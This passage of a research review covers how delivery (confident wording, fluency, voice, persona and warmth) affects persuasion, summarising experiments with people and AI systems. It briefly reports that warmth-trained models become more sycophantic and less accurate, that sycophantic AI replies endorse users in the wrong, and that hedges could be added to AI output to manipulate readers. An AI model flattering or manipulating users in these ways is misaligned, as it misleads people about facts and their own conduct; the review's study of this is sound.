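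Marketing research on human persuasion gives some idea of what to expect. Kim and colleagues describe work by Oba and Berger that compared hedges and found "probably" more persuasive than "possibly", and "I feel like" more persuasive than "It feels like". The first result is expected if people respond to the claim itself, since "probably" expresses a higher likelihood. The second is closer to a pure delivery effect, and is a reason not to assume that a first-person hedge always weakens a message, as it seemed to do in the medical experiment. Kim and colleagues warn that someone could add expressions of uncertainty to an AI's output to make it more persuasive, whether or not it was true.

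Confidence could matter more for political arguments than for trivia, because a prediction such as "this policy will lower rents" may take years to prove wrong and may never be checked. It could also matter less, because readers expect advocates to sound sure and may discount their confidence.

An experiment could test this by giving people strong or weak arguments for a policy in confident or hedged wording, with several versions of each. Some people would then learn that one supporting fact was false. If readers had treated the confidence as evidence, the correction should reduce support more for the confident version than for the hedged one, as it did with the witnesses. If the confident version kept its advantage, that would suggest that its wording had persuaded people in a way that finding an error could not undo.

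## Fluency and polish of the wording

The colour of the letters carries no information about an argument, unlike a confident tone, which shows how sure the author claims to be. But colour affects how easily people read the argument. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and some think people mistake it for a sign of truth.

### From ease of reading to belief

The idea grew out of research on repetition. People are more likely to judge a statement true if they have met it before, which could be sensible if they remember hearing it and infer that other people believe it. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes an experiment by Begg and colleagues that this kind of memory does not explain. Half of the statements came from a man and half from a woman, and participants knew that one of the two always said false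 things. Later, they were still more likely to judge that speaker's statements true than statements they had never heard. They had apparently forgotten who said what, but the statements had become easier to process.

The proposed chain from ease to belief has four steps:

1. Repetition, clear print, rhyme or common words make a statement easier to process.
2. The reader notices the ease but not what caused it.
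3. The ease makes the statement feel familiar.
4. The reader concludes that it is probably true.

Researchers disagree about the third step. Some think readers infer truth directly from ease because they have learned that the two tend to occur together. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, argues that ease can influence people's answers to each of several questions they ask about a claim, such as whether it fits what they know, whether evidence supports it and whether others accept it.

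### Colour contrast and its replications

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, changed only how visible the words were. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier-to-read ones significantly more often.

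The colour of the letters gives no information about where Osorno is, so this is an unusually pure delivery effect. It was also small. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) put it at 0.13 standard deviations in *The differential effects of fluency*, which also reviews later experiments. Parks and Toth found no significant overall effect of making statements easier to read. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke found an effect of 0.51 and argued that ease matters most when it is unexpected, as when a clear statement follows several faint ones.

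In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) tested that argument in two online studies, one preregistered. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours did affect processing. But neither the contrast nor a sudden change in it affected which statements they judged true. Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones and concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought. Another possibility is that people read faster without feeling any difference, in which case the second step of the chain did not occur.

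The evidence on repetition is much stronger. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* combines 182 studies with a total of 31,184 people and estimates an effect of 0.37 standard deviations (0.30 to 0.44) after correcting for publication bias. This doesn't prove that ease of reading matters less than ease from repetition, because repetition may have made the statements easier than a change of colour did. A reviewer of the meta-analysis points out in the published *Peer Review File* that a fair comparison would need colours and repetitions that make statements feel equally easy.

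### Teaching people that easy means false

If people have learned to associate ease with truth, it should be possible to teach them the opposite. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, tried this with obviously true or false statements, such as "Aluminum is heavier than gold". People judged each statement and learned whether they were right. One group saw all the true statements in high contrast and all the false ones in low contrast, while another group saw the reverse.

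Everyone then judged obscure statements, such as one about how cactuses reproduce, without feedback. The first group judged high-contrast statements true more often, as in the earlier experiments. The second group judged low-contrast statements true more often. These effects were very large, between 1.09 and 1.65 standard deviations in one experiment, but they don't show how much contrast matters in ordinary reading, because people had just seen about 60 examples in which contrast predicted truth perfectly.

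After training with colours, people in the reversed group also became more likely to judge new statements true than repeated ones. Repeated statements have no special colour, so this result counts against the possibility that people noticed the rule about colours and applied it deliberately, without any feeling of ease. But when Silva and colleagues varied colour and repetition at the same time, the reversal that people had learned with colours no longer carried over to repetition. In another experiment, with 45 students, they found the link between repetition and truth harder to reverse than the link between contrast and truth. They suggest that a short training session can't undo a lifetime in which repeated statements were usually true.

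The reversal is good evidence that people can change how they interpret ease. It is weaker evidence that they originally learned to treat ease as a sign of truth, because training could also override a tendency they were born with.

Bayes' theorem gives the conditions under which relying on ease makes sense:

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / P(easy)

Reber and Unkelbach argue that ease of reading is a reliable cue to truth in real life if most of the statements people encounter are true, because repetition then makes true statements easier to read more often than false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the statements someone reads are true, and that 60% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones are easy to read. An easy statement is then true with probability 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 60%, so ease is a slightly useful cue. If a language model polishes every statement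 until 90% of both kinds are easy, the probability falls to 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 50%, and ease is no longer informative. Readers who haven't noticed the change will still rely on it.

### Needless long words

Polish can also make a text harder to read. Oppenheimer (2006) polled 110 Stanford undergraduates for *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, and 86.4% admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He ran five experiments to test whether complicated language has that effect.

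In the first experiment, students decided whether to admit an applicant to graduate school after reading an excerpt from a personal statement. Oppenheimer made the excerpts harder by replacing every noun, verb and adjective with the longest suitable synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. An intermediate version, with every third word replaced, scored between the two versions in the table. The other experiments used different texts and ways of making them hard to read. The p-values below are two-sided and calculated from his test statistics.

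| Easier version | Harder version | People | Rating of easier | Rating of harder | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original personal statement | Longest synonyms | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 | .09 |
| Simpler translation of Descartes | More complex translation | 39 | 5.6 | 4.8 | .06 |
| Dissertation abstract with short synonyms | Original abstract | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 | .05 |
| Times New Roman | Italic Juice ITC, a hard-to-read font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 | .10 |
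| Normal print | Faint, streaky print | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 | .01 |

The first row is a score for admission from −7 to 7, and the others are ratings of the author's intelligence from 1 to 7. In the first four experiments, students preferred the easier version. Oppenheimer reports all four results as significant, but none is clearly significant on a two-sided test. Together they are stronger evidence than any one alone, provided no unsuccessful experiments went unreported.

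The first result might have been due to clumsy sentences, which mechanical substitution can produce. But in the third experiment, mechanically replacing long words with short ones improved the ratings, which counts against that explanation. These versions still differed in content, because few synonyms mean exactly the same thing.

The long words may also have given readers a sensible reason to think less of the author, since someone who chooses obscure words where plain ones would do may well be a worse writer or a less clear thinker. The font was less likely to have this effect. Oppenheimer printed the instructions in the same font as the essay so that students would attribute the choice to the experimenter, and interviews with five of them suggested that they did. This makes the font experiment the best test of whether ease of reading itself matters, but its p-value is the highest of the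 five experiments.

In the last experiment, students rated an essay's writer as more intelligent when the print was faint from an obvious lack of toner. Oppenheimer thinks they knew why the essay was hard to read, tried to allow for it and overcorrected. That would fit the second step of the chain, in which ease influences people only if they don't know its cause. The experiment used 27 students and one essay, so the result needs replication.

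All five experiments measured opinions of an author or an application, so they are not direct evidence about whether people believe what a text claims. Oppenheimer notes that experts may find jargon easy to read and take its absence as a sign that the author is an outsider. A professional tone could therefore help an AI system with one audience and hurt it with another.

### Text polished by a language model

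Readers often find AI-written text easier to read. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who compared pairs of texts found the human one more readable only about 30% of the time. But *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that the AI-written articles were more complex and harder to read than the human ones. Experimenters therefore need to measure whether a language model has made a text more fluent.

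Few experiments seem to have used a language model to polish a set of claims, confirmed that the claims stayed the same and then measured whether people believed them. Several come close. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) compared human posts with AI-altered versions and found that readers rated them almost equally trustworthy and transparent. But the alterations went well beyond polish. Across the 48 posts, they increased the number of words by 42% on average and the number of paragraphs by 92%. Better wording may have made no difference, or padding may have cancelled its benefit.

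In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read scientific texts either in their original form or after AI systems had passed them to one another many times. Readers found the passed-on versions more credible, whether the original was hedged or assertive, but their intentions to act on the information did not rise in proportion. The AI systems had also made hedged language more assertive, so the claims were no longer quite the same, and the experiment can't separate the effect of smoother wording from that of more confident wording.

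Text that is easy to read can affect writers as well as readers. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people who edited an AI-written scientific abstract were more confident in the result than those who edited a human-written one. Most of that difference disappeared after adjusting for how readable they found the abstract. When the editors had not known who wrote the original, reviewers were about as likely to accept the edited abstracts in both groups. The more confident editors apparently did not produce noticeably better abstracts, though the original texts differed in more than readability.

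Checking that polish has left the content alone is difficult even for experts. For *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers in language processing judged whether rewrites of 282 scientific claims kept their meaning. They agreed that changes were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed. *Style over Substance?* (2026) used an automatic check instead, comparing embeddings of the original and rewritten passages. This is quick, but "the drug may work" and "the drug works" could easily pass as similar. (Both papers tested how language models respond to the rewrites, so they are not evidence about people.)

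*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) asked people whether human-written scientific findings or an AI's rewrites of them sounded more confident, without telling them which was which. Using this comparison alongside the list of claims described earlier would catch changes in certainty that the list might miss. Comparing a plain rewrite with a polished one would help with the other side effects.

### Telling better understanding from mere ease

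Clear writing can persuade people by helping them see a strong argument that a confusing explanation had hidden. Readers who then agree are responding to the argument's reasons. Fluency is more worrying when it increases agreement without helping anyone understand.

To distinguish the two, researchers need to test comprehension. Oppenheimer asked students how difficult the text was, which measures how hard it felt, and a student might have called an essay difficult because they disliked it. It would be better to ask questions that people can answer correctly only if they have followed the argument. Suppose a text argues for a lower speed limit because accidents fell in a town that introduced one. Readers could say what happened to accidents there mostly from memory, but to say whether the argument would be weaker if accidents had fallen everywhere that year, they would need to understand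 how the evidence supports the conclusion.

Researchers would give people a strong or a weak argument in plain or awkward wording, then measure both comprehension and agreement.

| How smoother wording works | Comprehension | Agreement with strong argument | Agreement with weak argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people understand | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Feels like a sign of truth | Stays the same | Rises | Rises |

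Both could happen at once. Let *u* be the change in agreement due to better understanding, which is positive for the strong argument and negative for the weak one, and let *f* be the change due to ease alone. Then

effect on strong argument = f + u

effect on weak argument = f − u

If smoother wording raised agreement with the strong argument by 6 points and lowered agreement with the weak one by 2, *f* would be (6 − 2) / 2 = 2 points and *u* would be (6 + 2) / 2 = 4. This calculation assumes that understanding helps the strong argument exactly as much as it hurts the weak one, which is unlikely. The comprehension scores provide a separate check. If *u* appears large but comprehension has not changed, the assumption or the comprehension test is probably wrong.

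An equivalence test would be needed to conclude that people understood the two versions equally well. Adjusting for comprehension afterwards would not separate the two effects, for the same reason that adjusting for conversation length does not.

Readers can understand a polished paragraph that rests on a false statistic and still believe it, because they have no way of knowing that the statistic is false. For factual answers, researchers therefore need to measure not only comprehension but also sensitivity, which is how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones, using right and wrong answers with equally smooth wording.

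## Spoken delivery

A reader can reread a long sentence, but a listener has to keep up with the speaker. The listener also hears pitch, loudness, accent and pauses, which psychologists call *paralanguage*. Some of these features are informative, as when a hesitation reveals doubt. Speech can also give a stronger impression of a mind behind the words. Schroeder, Kardas and Epley concluded in 2017 that during a disagreement, speech reveals a more thoughtful mind than text does.

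A recording can differ from its transcript in many ways at once, even if every word is the same. Comparing them measures the combined effect of these differences.

### Easy and difficult messages in print, sound and video

Chaiken's master's thesis, *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change* (1975), tested whether the best medium depends on how hard a message is to follow. She and her supervisor, Alice Eagly, appear to have published the same experiment in 1976. In the message, a law student argued that a company did not owe its workers compensation for a lost Christmas bonus. The difficult version made the same arguments as the easy one but used longer sentences and rarer words, such as "wage accretion" for "wage increase".

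The 252 students read the message, heard it or watched it on video. The recordings lasted about seven minutes, and readers had seven minutes with the transcript. The transcript was about 955 words long, so most readers had time to reread the hard parts. The table shows how far opinions moved towards the company's side on a 15-point scale, compared with students who received no message.

| Version | Text | Audio | Video |
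|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.94 | 3.75 | 4.78 |
| Difficult | 4.73 | 2.32 | 3.02 |

The effect of the medium depended on how difficult the message was (interaction p < .001). The published statistics imply that video beat text by 1.8 points for the easy message (95% interval about 0.5 to 3.2), while text beat audio by 2.4 points for the difficult one (1.0 to 3.8). The experiment used one dispute and one actor, so the results may not hold for other messages.

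Chaiken's explanation is that people understand text better but accept speech and video more readily. There is good evidence that they understand text better. Readers recalled an average of 2.4 of the three arguments, listeners 2.0 and viewers 1.9, and comprehension was generally worst for the difficult recordings. Students also found those recordings less pleasant. Among listeners and viewers, the difference in persuasion between the easy and difficult versions disappeared after adjusting for both recall and pleasantness. But students reported both after giving their opinions, so the adjustment can't establish that poor understanding made the message less persuasive.

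Chaiken found little direct evidence for the second half of her explanation, that people accept speech and video more readily. Her explanation also doesn't show why the difficult written version changed opinions more than the easy one, although readers understood both about equally well. That difference was not significant at the 1% level she used for such comparisons. If it is real, it goes against Oppenheimer's finding that needlessly complicated wording makes an author seem less intelligent.

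People can remember a message less well when it is delivered on video. Corston and Colman (1997), in *Modality of Communication and Recall of Health-Related Information*, gave 108 students the same health warning, word for word, in print, on audiotape or as a video of someone talking. Recall was worse for the video than for either print or audio. Seeing the speaker may have distracted people from the warning.

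A voice can also make a speaker less appealing. Chaiken's students rated the law student as colder and less attractive as a person when they only heard him than when they read his words or watched him. A textbook chapter, *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (2016), advises persuaders to appear live or on video if the audience likes them, and to use writing or audio if it doesn't.

### Political videos and their transcripts

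Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, used far more messages than Chaiken. Their first study had 4,266 Americans and 48 political advertisements, and their second had 3,343 Americans and 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch the video, read a transcript or receive nothing. The transcripts contained every spoken word and described the important visuals.

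The researchers measured whether people believed that the event in the video had happened, for instance that Senator Bernie Sanders had said public college should be free. They separately measured whether people agreed that it should be free. All effects below are in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video minus transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
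| Agreement with the message, video minus transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share it, video minus transcript | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Agreement with the message, transcript minus no message | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The 95% intervals for video's advantage in changing attitudes were 0.05 to 0.11 and 0.07 to 0.16 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, the estimates amount to 2 or 3 points. Because the statistical model allowed the effect to differ between messages, these results are much better evidence about political videos in general than results from any single clip would be.

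This advantage was "minimal" in absolute terms but large relative to the transcripts' effect. The advertisements moved attitudes by 0.07 as transcripts and about 0.15 as videos, so showing the video roughly doubled the effect. Wittenberg and colleagues attribute as much as half of video's persuasive effect to something other than the information in it. They add that the true advantage may be smaller, because a campaign that wanted to persuade in writing would publish an article, not an annotated transcript.

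We can't tell from these experiments how much of the advantage came from the voices, because the videos also had pictures and nobody heard the audio alone. The content was not perfectly fixed either, since a written description of a scene leaves out much of what a viewer sees.

The larger effect on belief seems reasonable. Footage of Sanders making a claim is better evidence that he made it than a typed quotation, which anyone could invent. But this depends on video being hard to fake, and AI systems that generate realistic footage make video weaker evidence. The footage is no evidence on whether college should be free, which may be why video changed attitudes much less.

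### Persuading with the voice alone

Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, compared two recordings of the same person reading the same words. They asked each speaker to read a positive review twice, once normally and once in a way that might persuade a listener. Each listener heard one recording. The first two experiments used a review of a television, and the others used reviews of a task that involved recognising emotions in faces.

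| Experiment | Speakers | Listeners | Outcome | Normal reading | Persuasive reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 713 | Attitude (1 to 7) | 5.01 | 5.17 |
| 2 | 49 | 1,104 | Attitude (1 to 7) | 4.78 | 4.98 |
| 3 | 45 | 1,086 | Attitude (1 to 7) | 4.51 | 4.86 |
| 4 | 2 | 1,313 | Chose the task | 76% | 81% |

The effects on attitudes were 0.15, 0.18 and 0.28 standard deviations. The first was only just significant (p = .049), and the second experiment reused some of the first experiment's speakers. The fourth experiment is the only one in which listeners made a choice, between the task in the review and an alternative. It used only two speakers. Van Zant and Berger selected them because they had changed their loudness in a typical way and had changed little else, so the result may not extend to other voices.

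Van Zant and Berger attribute the effect to confidence. Listeners rated the persuasive readings as more confident in every experiment, by 0.19 to 0.49 standard deviations. They argue that a confident voice makes the speaker seem to like the product more, without making them seem insincere. In the first two experiments, adjusting for perceived confidence removed most of the difference in attitudes. But the researchers randomised which reading listeners heard, not how confident they found it, so someone who liked the television for another reason might also have judged the reviewer more confident.

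Software measurements of the recordings showed that, in the first three experiments, speakers who were trying to persuade spoke louder, faster and at a higher pitch, and varied their loudness more. Only loudness and variation in loudness predicted listeners' attitudes. Adjusting for these two reduced the estimated effect of a persuasive reading only from 0.10 to 0.09, so most of the effect must have come from something else in the voice.

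Intonation may be one way that spoken delivery affects persuasion. *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion* (Vaughan-Johnston, 2024) reports that a falling pitch makes a speaker sound confident and, under some conditions, more persuasive. Van Zant and Berger found no sign that intonation mattered, but their speakers did not change it much when they tried to persuade, so their recordings were a poor test of its effect.

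Listeners could notice that a speaker was trying to persuade them and still be persuaded. In the third experiment, they were more likely to say that the speaker was obviously trying to persuade them after hearing a persuasive reading. Van Zant and Berger conclude that the voice does not work by going unnoticed. They also note that it worked about as well when listeners read that the manufacturer had paid for the review, or heard the speaker admit to wanting to convince them.

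This further support is weak because it relies on interactions that were not significant. With 713 listeners, the first experiment had 80% power only to detect interactions of about 0.42 standard deviations or more, nearly three times the average effect of the voice. It could therefore have missed the change even if the disclosure had removed the effect completely.

It is reasonable to take enthusiasm in a friend's voice as some evidence that she likes her television. But these speakers were reading a script and could win a gift card if they persuaded a listener, so listeners who made the same inference about them were misled.

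Chaiken had also varied vocal confidence. Her actor recorded each message once with a confident tone and gestures and once without. Students rated him as more expert when he was confident, but she found no significant effect on opinions. In averages calculated from her audio and video results, opinions changed by 3.78 points with confident delivery and 3.16 without. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 1.6. The difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, close to what Van Zant and Berger found with far larger samples, so the two sets of results do not really conflict.

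Both experiments had clearer effects on ratings of the speaker than on opinions of the message. *An investigation of the effects of language style and communication modality* also measured both, comparing powerful language with powerless language (which includes hedges and hesitations) in print, audio and audiovisual form. The medium changed how much the style affected attitudes to the speaker's recommendation, but not how much it affected opinions of the speaker. A voice that listeners rate as confident or expert may therefore persuade them no better than one they rate lower.

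### Speaking with an AI system

Most tests of AI persuasion, including Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI systems and expert persuaders, have used text. Adding live speech to such a test changes what both sides say as well as how it sounds.

In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, Jain and Wang (2026) analysed 957 debates about business strategy between 203 students and an AI system that always took the opposing side. Comparing debates by the same student and allowing for differences between topics, they found that students used about 263 more words when they spoke than when they typed, a large difference given that the average across all the debates was 375. Students who spoke also repeated themselves more and covered a wider range of ideas. The AI system replied to whatever students said, so it would have had different points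 to answer when they spoke.

The students chose whether to speak or type, so some of the difference could reflect when they felt like talking. It can't be explained by talkative students always choosing speech, because 92% of students used both at some point. Jain and Wang did randomise whether the AI system had a male or a female voice, and found no effect on any outcome. But they measured only what students said, not whether anyone changed their mind, so neither result is evidence about how persuasive an AI voice is.

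To isolate the effect of a synthetic voice, researchers would need to give up the conversation and fix the script. They could compare four versions of the same AI-written argument:

- text that people read at their own pace
- text that appears on the screen at the speed of speech
- a synthetic voice with a flat tone
- the same voice with a confident tone, at the same speed

Comparing the two texts would show what people lose when they can't control the pace. Comparing the timed text with the flat voice would show what hearing the words adds, and comparing the voices would show the effect of vocal confidence. Chaiken's results suggest including both simple and complicated arguments, since averaging over them could hide opposite effects.

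Synthetic speech makes it easier to vary one feature of a voice at a time. When Van Zant and Berger asked people to sound persuasive, several features of their voices changed together, whereas software can make a voice louder without changing the timing of the words. Editing one feature can still change others, so researchers would need to measure the finished recordings.

Researchers should also ask listeners whether they thought the voice was human. A person's tone can reveal how strongly they hold an opinion, so vocal confidence can be evidence. But the company that runs an AI system can give it the same confident tone for good and bad recommendations. If the confident voice persuaded only listeners who took it for a person, that would support Van Zant and Berger's account, in which listeners treat confidence as a sign of what the speaker thinks. If it worked equally well on listeners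 who knew it was synthetic, those listeners would be either attributing opinions to the software or responding to the sound itself.

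## Humanlike persona and warmth

A voice is one of many features that can make an AI system seem like a person. *Persona cues* present the system as someone in particular. They include a name, a face, first-person speech, claims to have feelings, a dialect, and an introduction that calls the system a companion. *Warmth cues* express goodwill towards the user through friendliness, empathy or validation (telling people that their feelings or actions make sense).

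A name and a picture are the easiest humanlike cues to add to a fixed message. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) describes a chatbot that some people met as "AI-Bot-002", with a picture of a robot, and others as "Jamie", with a cartoon silhouette of a person. The silhouette showed only the back of Jamie's head, so it did not indicate an expression, gender or ethnicity. Experimenters can also add greetings and emojis without changing the argument.

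Other persona cues add claims. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), a chatbot called Benji told people that it loved animals and had worked for the Animal Rescue League for two years, while the version without a persona said only "Hi!" Benji's claims gave anyone who believed them some reason to trust what it said about animals. First-person speech can make an answer less certain, since "I think" is also a hedge, and a dialect can change the wording of every sentence. Validation is the hardest cue to separate from content, because telling someone "you were right to be angry" means taking their side.

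### A warm version of a four-sentence argument

The first column of the invented example below is a case for opening a town's library on Sundays. The second is what a language model might write if asked to make the text warmer. Italics mark every addition.

| Plain version | Warm version | What the additions are |
|---|---|---|
| The town should open its library on Sundays. | *What a thoughtful question! I'm so glad we agree that* the town should open its library on Sundays. | A compliment, then an agreement |
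| Many people who work on weekdays can visit only at weekends. | Many people who work *so hard* on weekdays can visit only at weekends, *and I know how frustrating that is*. | A compliment to people with jobs, then claims that the situation is frustrating and that the chatbot knows the feeling |
| In a six-month trial, a nearby town had 12% more visits. | In a six-month trial, a nearby town had 12% more visits, *and families loved it*. | A claim about the trial |
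| Sunday opening would cost each household £2 a year. | Sunday opening would cost each household *only* £2 a year, *so you can feel good about supporting it*. | A claim that £2 is a small amount, then a claim that supporting the plan is right |

"Families loved it" is new evidence, and the model may have made it up. "Only" is easier to miss, but it preempts an objection about cost. If the warm version persuaded more people, these additions could be the reason. The compliments don't change the argument, although some readers may take them as a sign that someone wants to win them over.

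A researcher could keep a four-sentence argument the same and add a friendly greeting before it and an emoji after it. This is much milder than the warmth people may get from a chatbot trained to be warm. Yazan and colleagues cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to use even surface-level warmth can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A fixed-content experiment can therefore measure only part of the effect of making a model friendlier.

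When people ask about their own behaviour, validation is the content of the reply rather than part of its delivery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 804 people a description of a personal conflict and an AI's reply to one of the people in it, whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. Some replies endorsed what the person had done and others sided with the forum. The researchers also varied whether the reply's style was humanlike or machine-like.

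Participants answered as if they were the person in the conflict. Those who read an endorsing reply rated themselves about 2 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about 1.4 points less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues report that these effects held for both styles. They also found that endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. Because the two kinds of reply contained different reasons, the gap between their readers is not a delivery effect.

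### Warmth around the same arguments

Yazan and colleagues came closer to testing warmth alone in the experiment where they gave their assistant pre-written arguments. 407 people in the UK read about Harborview, a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts had recommended a budget to cover the project's risks. Approving it would leave less money for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

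They then talked to an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards they answered both questions again. Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion as

confidence in the experts before − confidence in the experts after

The warm assistants opened with a greeting that praised the question, such as "Great question", and used emojis. Half of the warm assistants and half of the neutral ones also *contextualized* their answers by mentioning the person's work, studies or hobbies and drawing analogies from them. No assistant received the person's decision about the budget, so none could flatter people by agreeing with it. The table shows the average loss of confidence in the experts, in points.

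| | Not contextualized | Contextualized |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| Warm | 4.0 | 8.2 |

The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. After adjustment for people's personality and experience with AI, warmth alone reduced persuasion by 7.7 points (95% interval 1.1 to 14.3) and contextualization alone reduced it by 7.6 (1.0 to 14.2). The assistant with both was 3.6 points less persuasive than the one with neither, but this difference was not significant. The interaction is the effect of warmth with contextualization minus its effect without it, which is (8.2 − 4.4) − (4.0 − 11.5) = 11.3 points, or 11.7 after adjustment (2.3 to 21.1).

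Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade, and that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. Personal references might also suit a warm assistant but seem odd from a neutral one. The researchers did not test any of these explanations.

Unlike contextualization, warmth did not make answers longer, but it made them easier to read. In answers without contextualization, it raised the score on a standard readability scale from 26 to 34. Adjusting for readability reduced the estimated effect of warmth alone by about a third, and the effect was no longer significant. As noted earlier, such an adjustment can't separate the effect of readability from that of warmth itself. Readability is an unlikely reason for the loss of persuasion, since research on fluency would predict that easier answers are more believable.

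A pattern in which two cues each do harm alone but cancel out together needs replication. The study had 80% power only for interactions of about 13 points or more, nearly twice the assistants' average persuasive effect of 7 points, so a significant interaction probably overstates the true one. Averaged over both kinds of answer, warmth reduced persuasion by 1.9 points, with a 90% interval from about −5.8 to 2.0. The data are therefore better evidence that this kind of warmth did not add much persuasion than that it reduced it.

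People's decisions varied less between versions of the assistant than their confidence did. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% in each version rejected it after talking to the assistant, and the differences were not significant.

The same researchers found the opposite effect in a quiz, where people agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers more often when it was warm. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the greatest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A warm or neutral chatbot displayed an answer to each question, and three of its six answers were wrong. People could check the answers elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

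This result should worry users most, but the evidence for it is weak. Each chatbot's users judged only about 300 wrong answers in total. A difference would have to be around 8 percentage points to reach statistical significance, so a significant result could easily overstate the true difference. Six questions are also too few to represent factual questions in general.

Yazan and colleagues think that warmth mainly helps people accept an answer when they feel uncertain, and that uncertainty may have mattered little in Harborview, where a bad decision had no consequences for anyone. Alternatively, people may not mind friendliness in an adviser who supplies a fact but may find it out of place in one who disputes an expert risk assessment. Either result could also be due to chance.

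### Introducing the model as a companion

A company can change how people think of an AI system before the system answers anything. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to watch one of three short videos about language models, or no video. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, but one presented language models as machines, one as tools and one as companions.

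In the first study, of 470 people, those who saw the companion video rated language models higher on mental capacities such as having intentions or remembering things. Their ratings averaged 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The difference came from emotional and cognitive capacities. Hardly anyone in any group thought a language model could have physical sensations such as tiredness.

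The second study tested whether this made people more willing to accept a model's answers. After the videos, 604 people answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, the imaginary chatbot from Kim and colleagues' earlier study of explanations. Every group saw answers from the same pool. Half of the answers were wrong, and half contained a contradiction.

| Video | Gave the same answer as Theta |
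|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

These differences were not significant. With about 1,200 responses per group, the study could have missed an effect of 3 or 4 percentage points, but probably not one of 10. The companion video again raised people's ratings of language models' mental capacities, so the lack of an effect on reliance was not due to the video failing to change people's views of the models.

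The groups did differ in how they responded to contradictions. Across all groups, people agreed with 85.2% of consistent answers and 62.3% of contradictory ones. Those who had seen the machine video agreed with 87.3% and 57.1%, a significantly larger drop. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine may help people stay vigilant. If so, the video made viewers more responsive to the quality of the reasons they read.

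These videos were a fairly weak persona cue because they described language models in general and Theta itself had no personality. People who have talked to the same named character every day for months may respond differently. Live conversations isolate a persona's effect less cleanly, but the live-conversation experiment by Boissin and colleagues, described earlier, also found no significant effect of a humanlike style on belief.

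### Answers in the user's own dialect

People often feel at ease with someone who talks as they do, so an AI system might gain trust by using its user's dialect. Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested this with 498 speakers of African American English and 487 people who used Queer slang. Everyone watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. They received suggestions in standard American English for one video and in their own dialect for the other. They could use each suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

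The suggestions combined a friendly phrase with a moderately confident one, such as "I would say it's". Basoah and colleagues had GPT-4 translate them and kept only translations that at least four of five reviewers recognised as the intended dialect. The table shows the score for standard English minus the score for the dialect, in standard deviations. Asterisks mark significant differences.

| Outcome | African American English | Queer slang |
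|---|---|---|
| Use of suggestions | 0.12* | 0.08 |
| Trust | 0.19* | −0.03 |
| Satisfaction | 0.20* | 0.07 |
| Lack of frustration | 0.21* | 0.25* |
| Social presence (a sense of connection) | −0.05 | −0.23* |

Speakers of African American English relied slightly less on an assistant that used their dialect than on one that didn't, contrary to what Basoah and colleagues had predicted. Their summary of the study reports the same for users of Queer slang, but that difference was not significant (p = .09). The analysis covers only the roughly 400 people in each group who noticed the dialect. Each of them used both assistants, so leaving out the others does not bias the comparison as it would if different people had used each assistant, but the result may not apply to people who don't notice the dialect.

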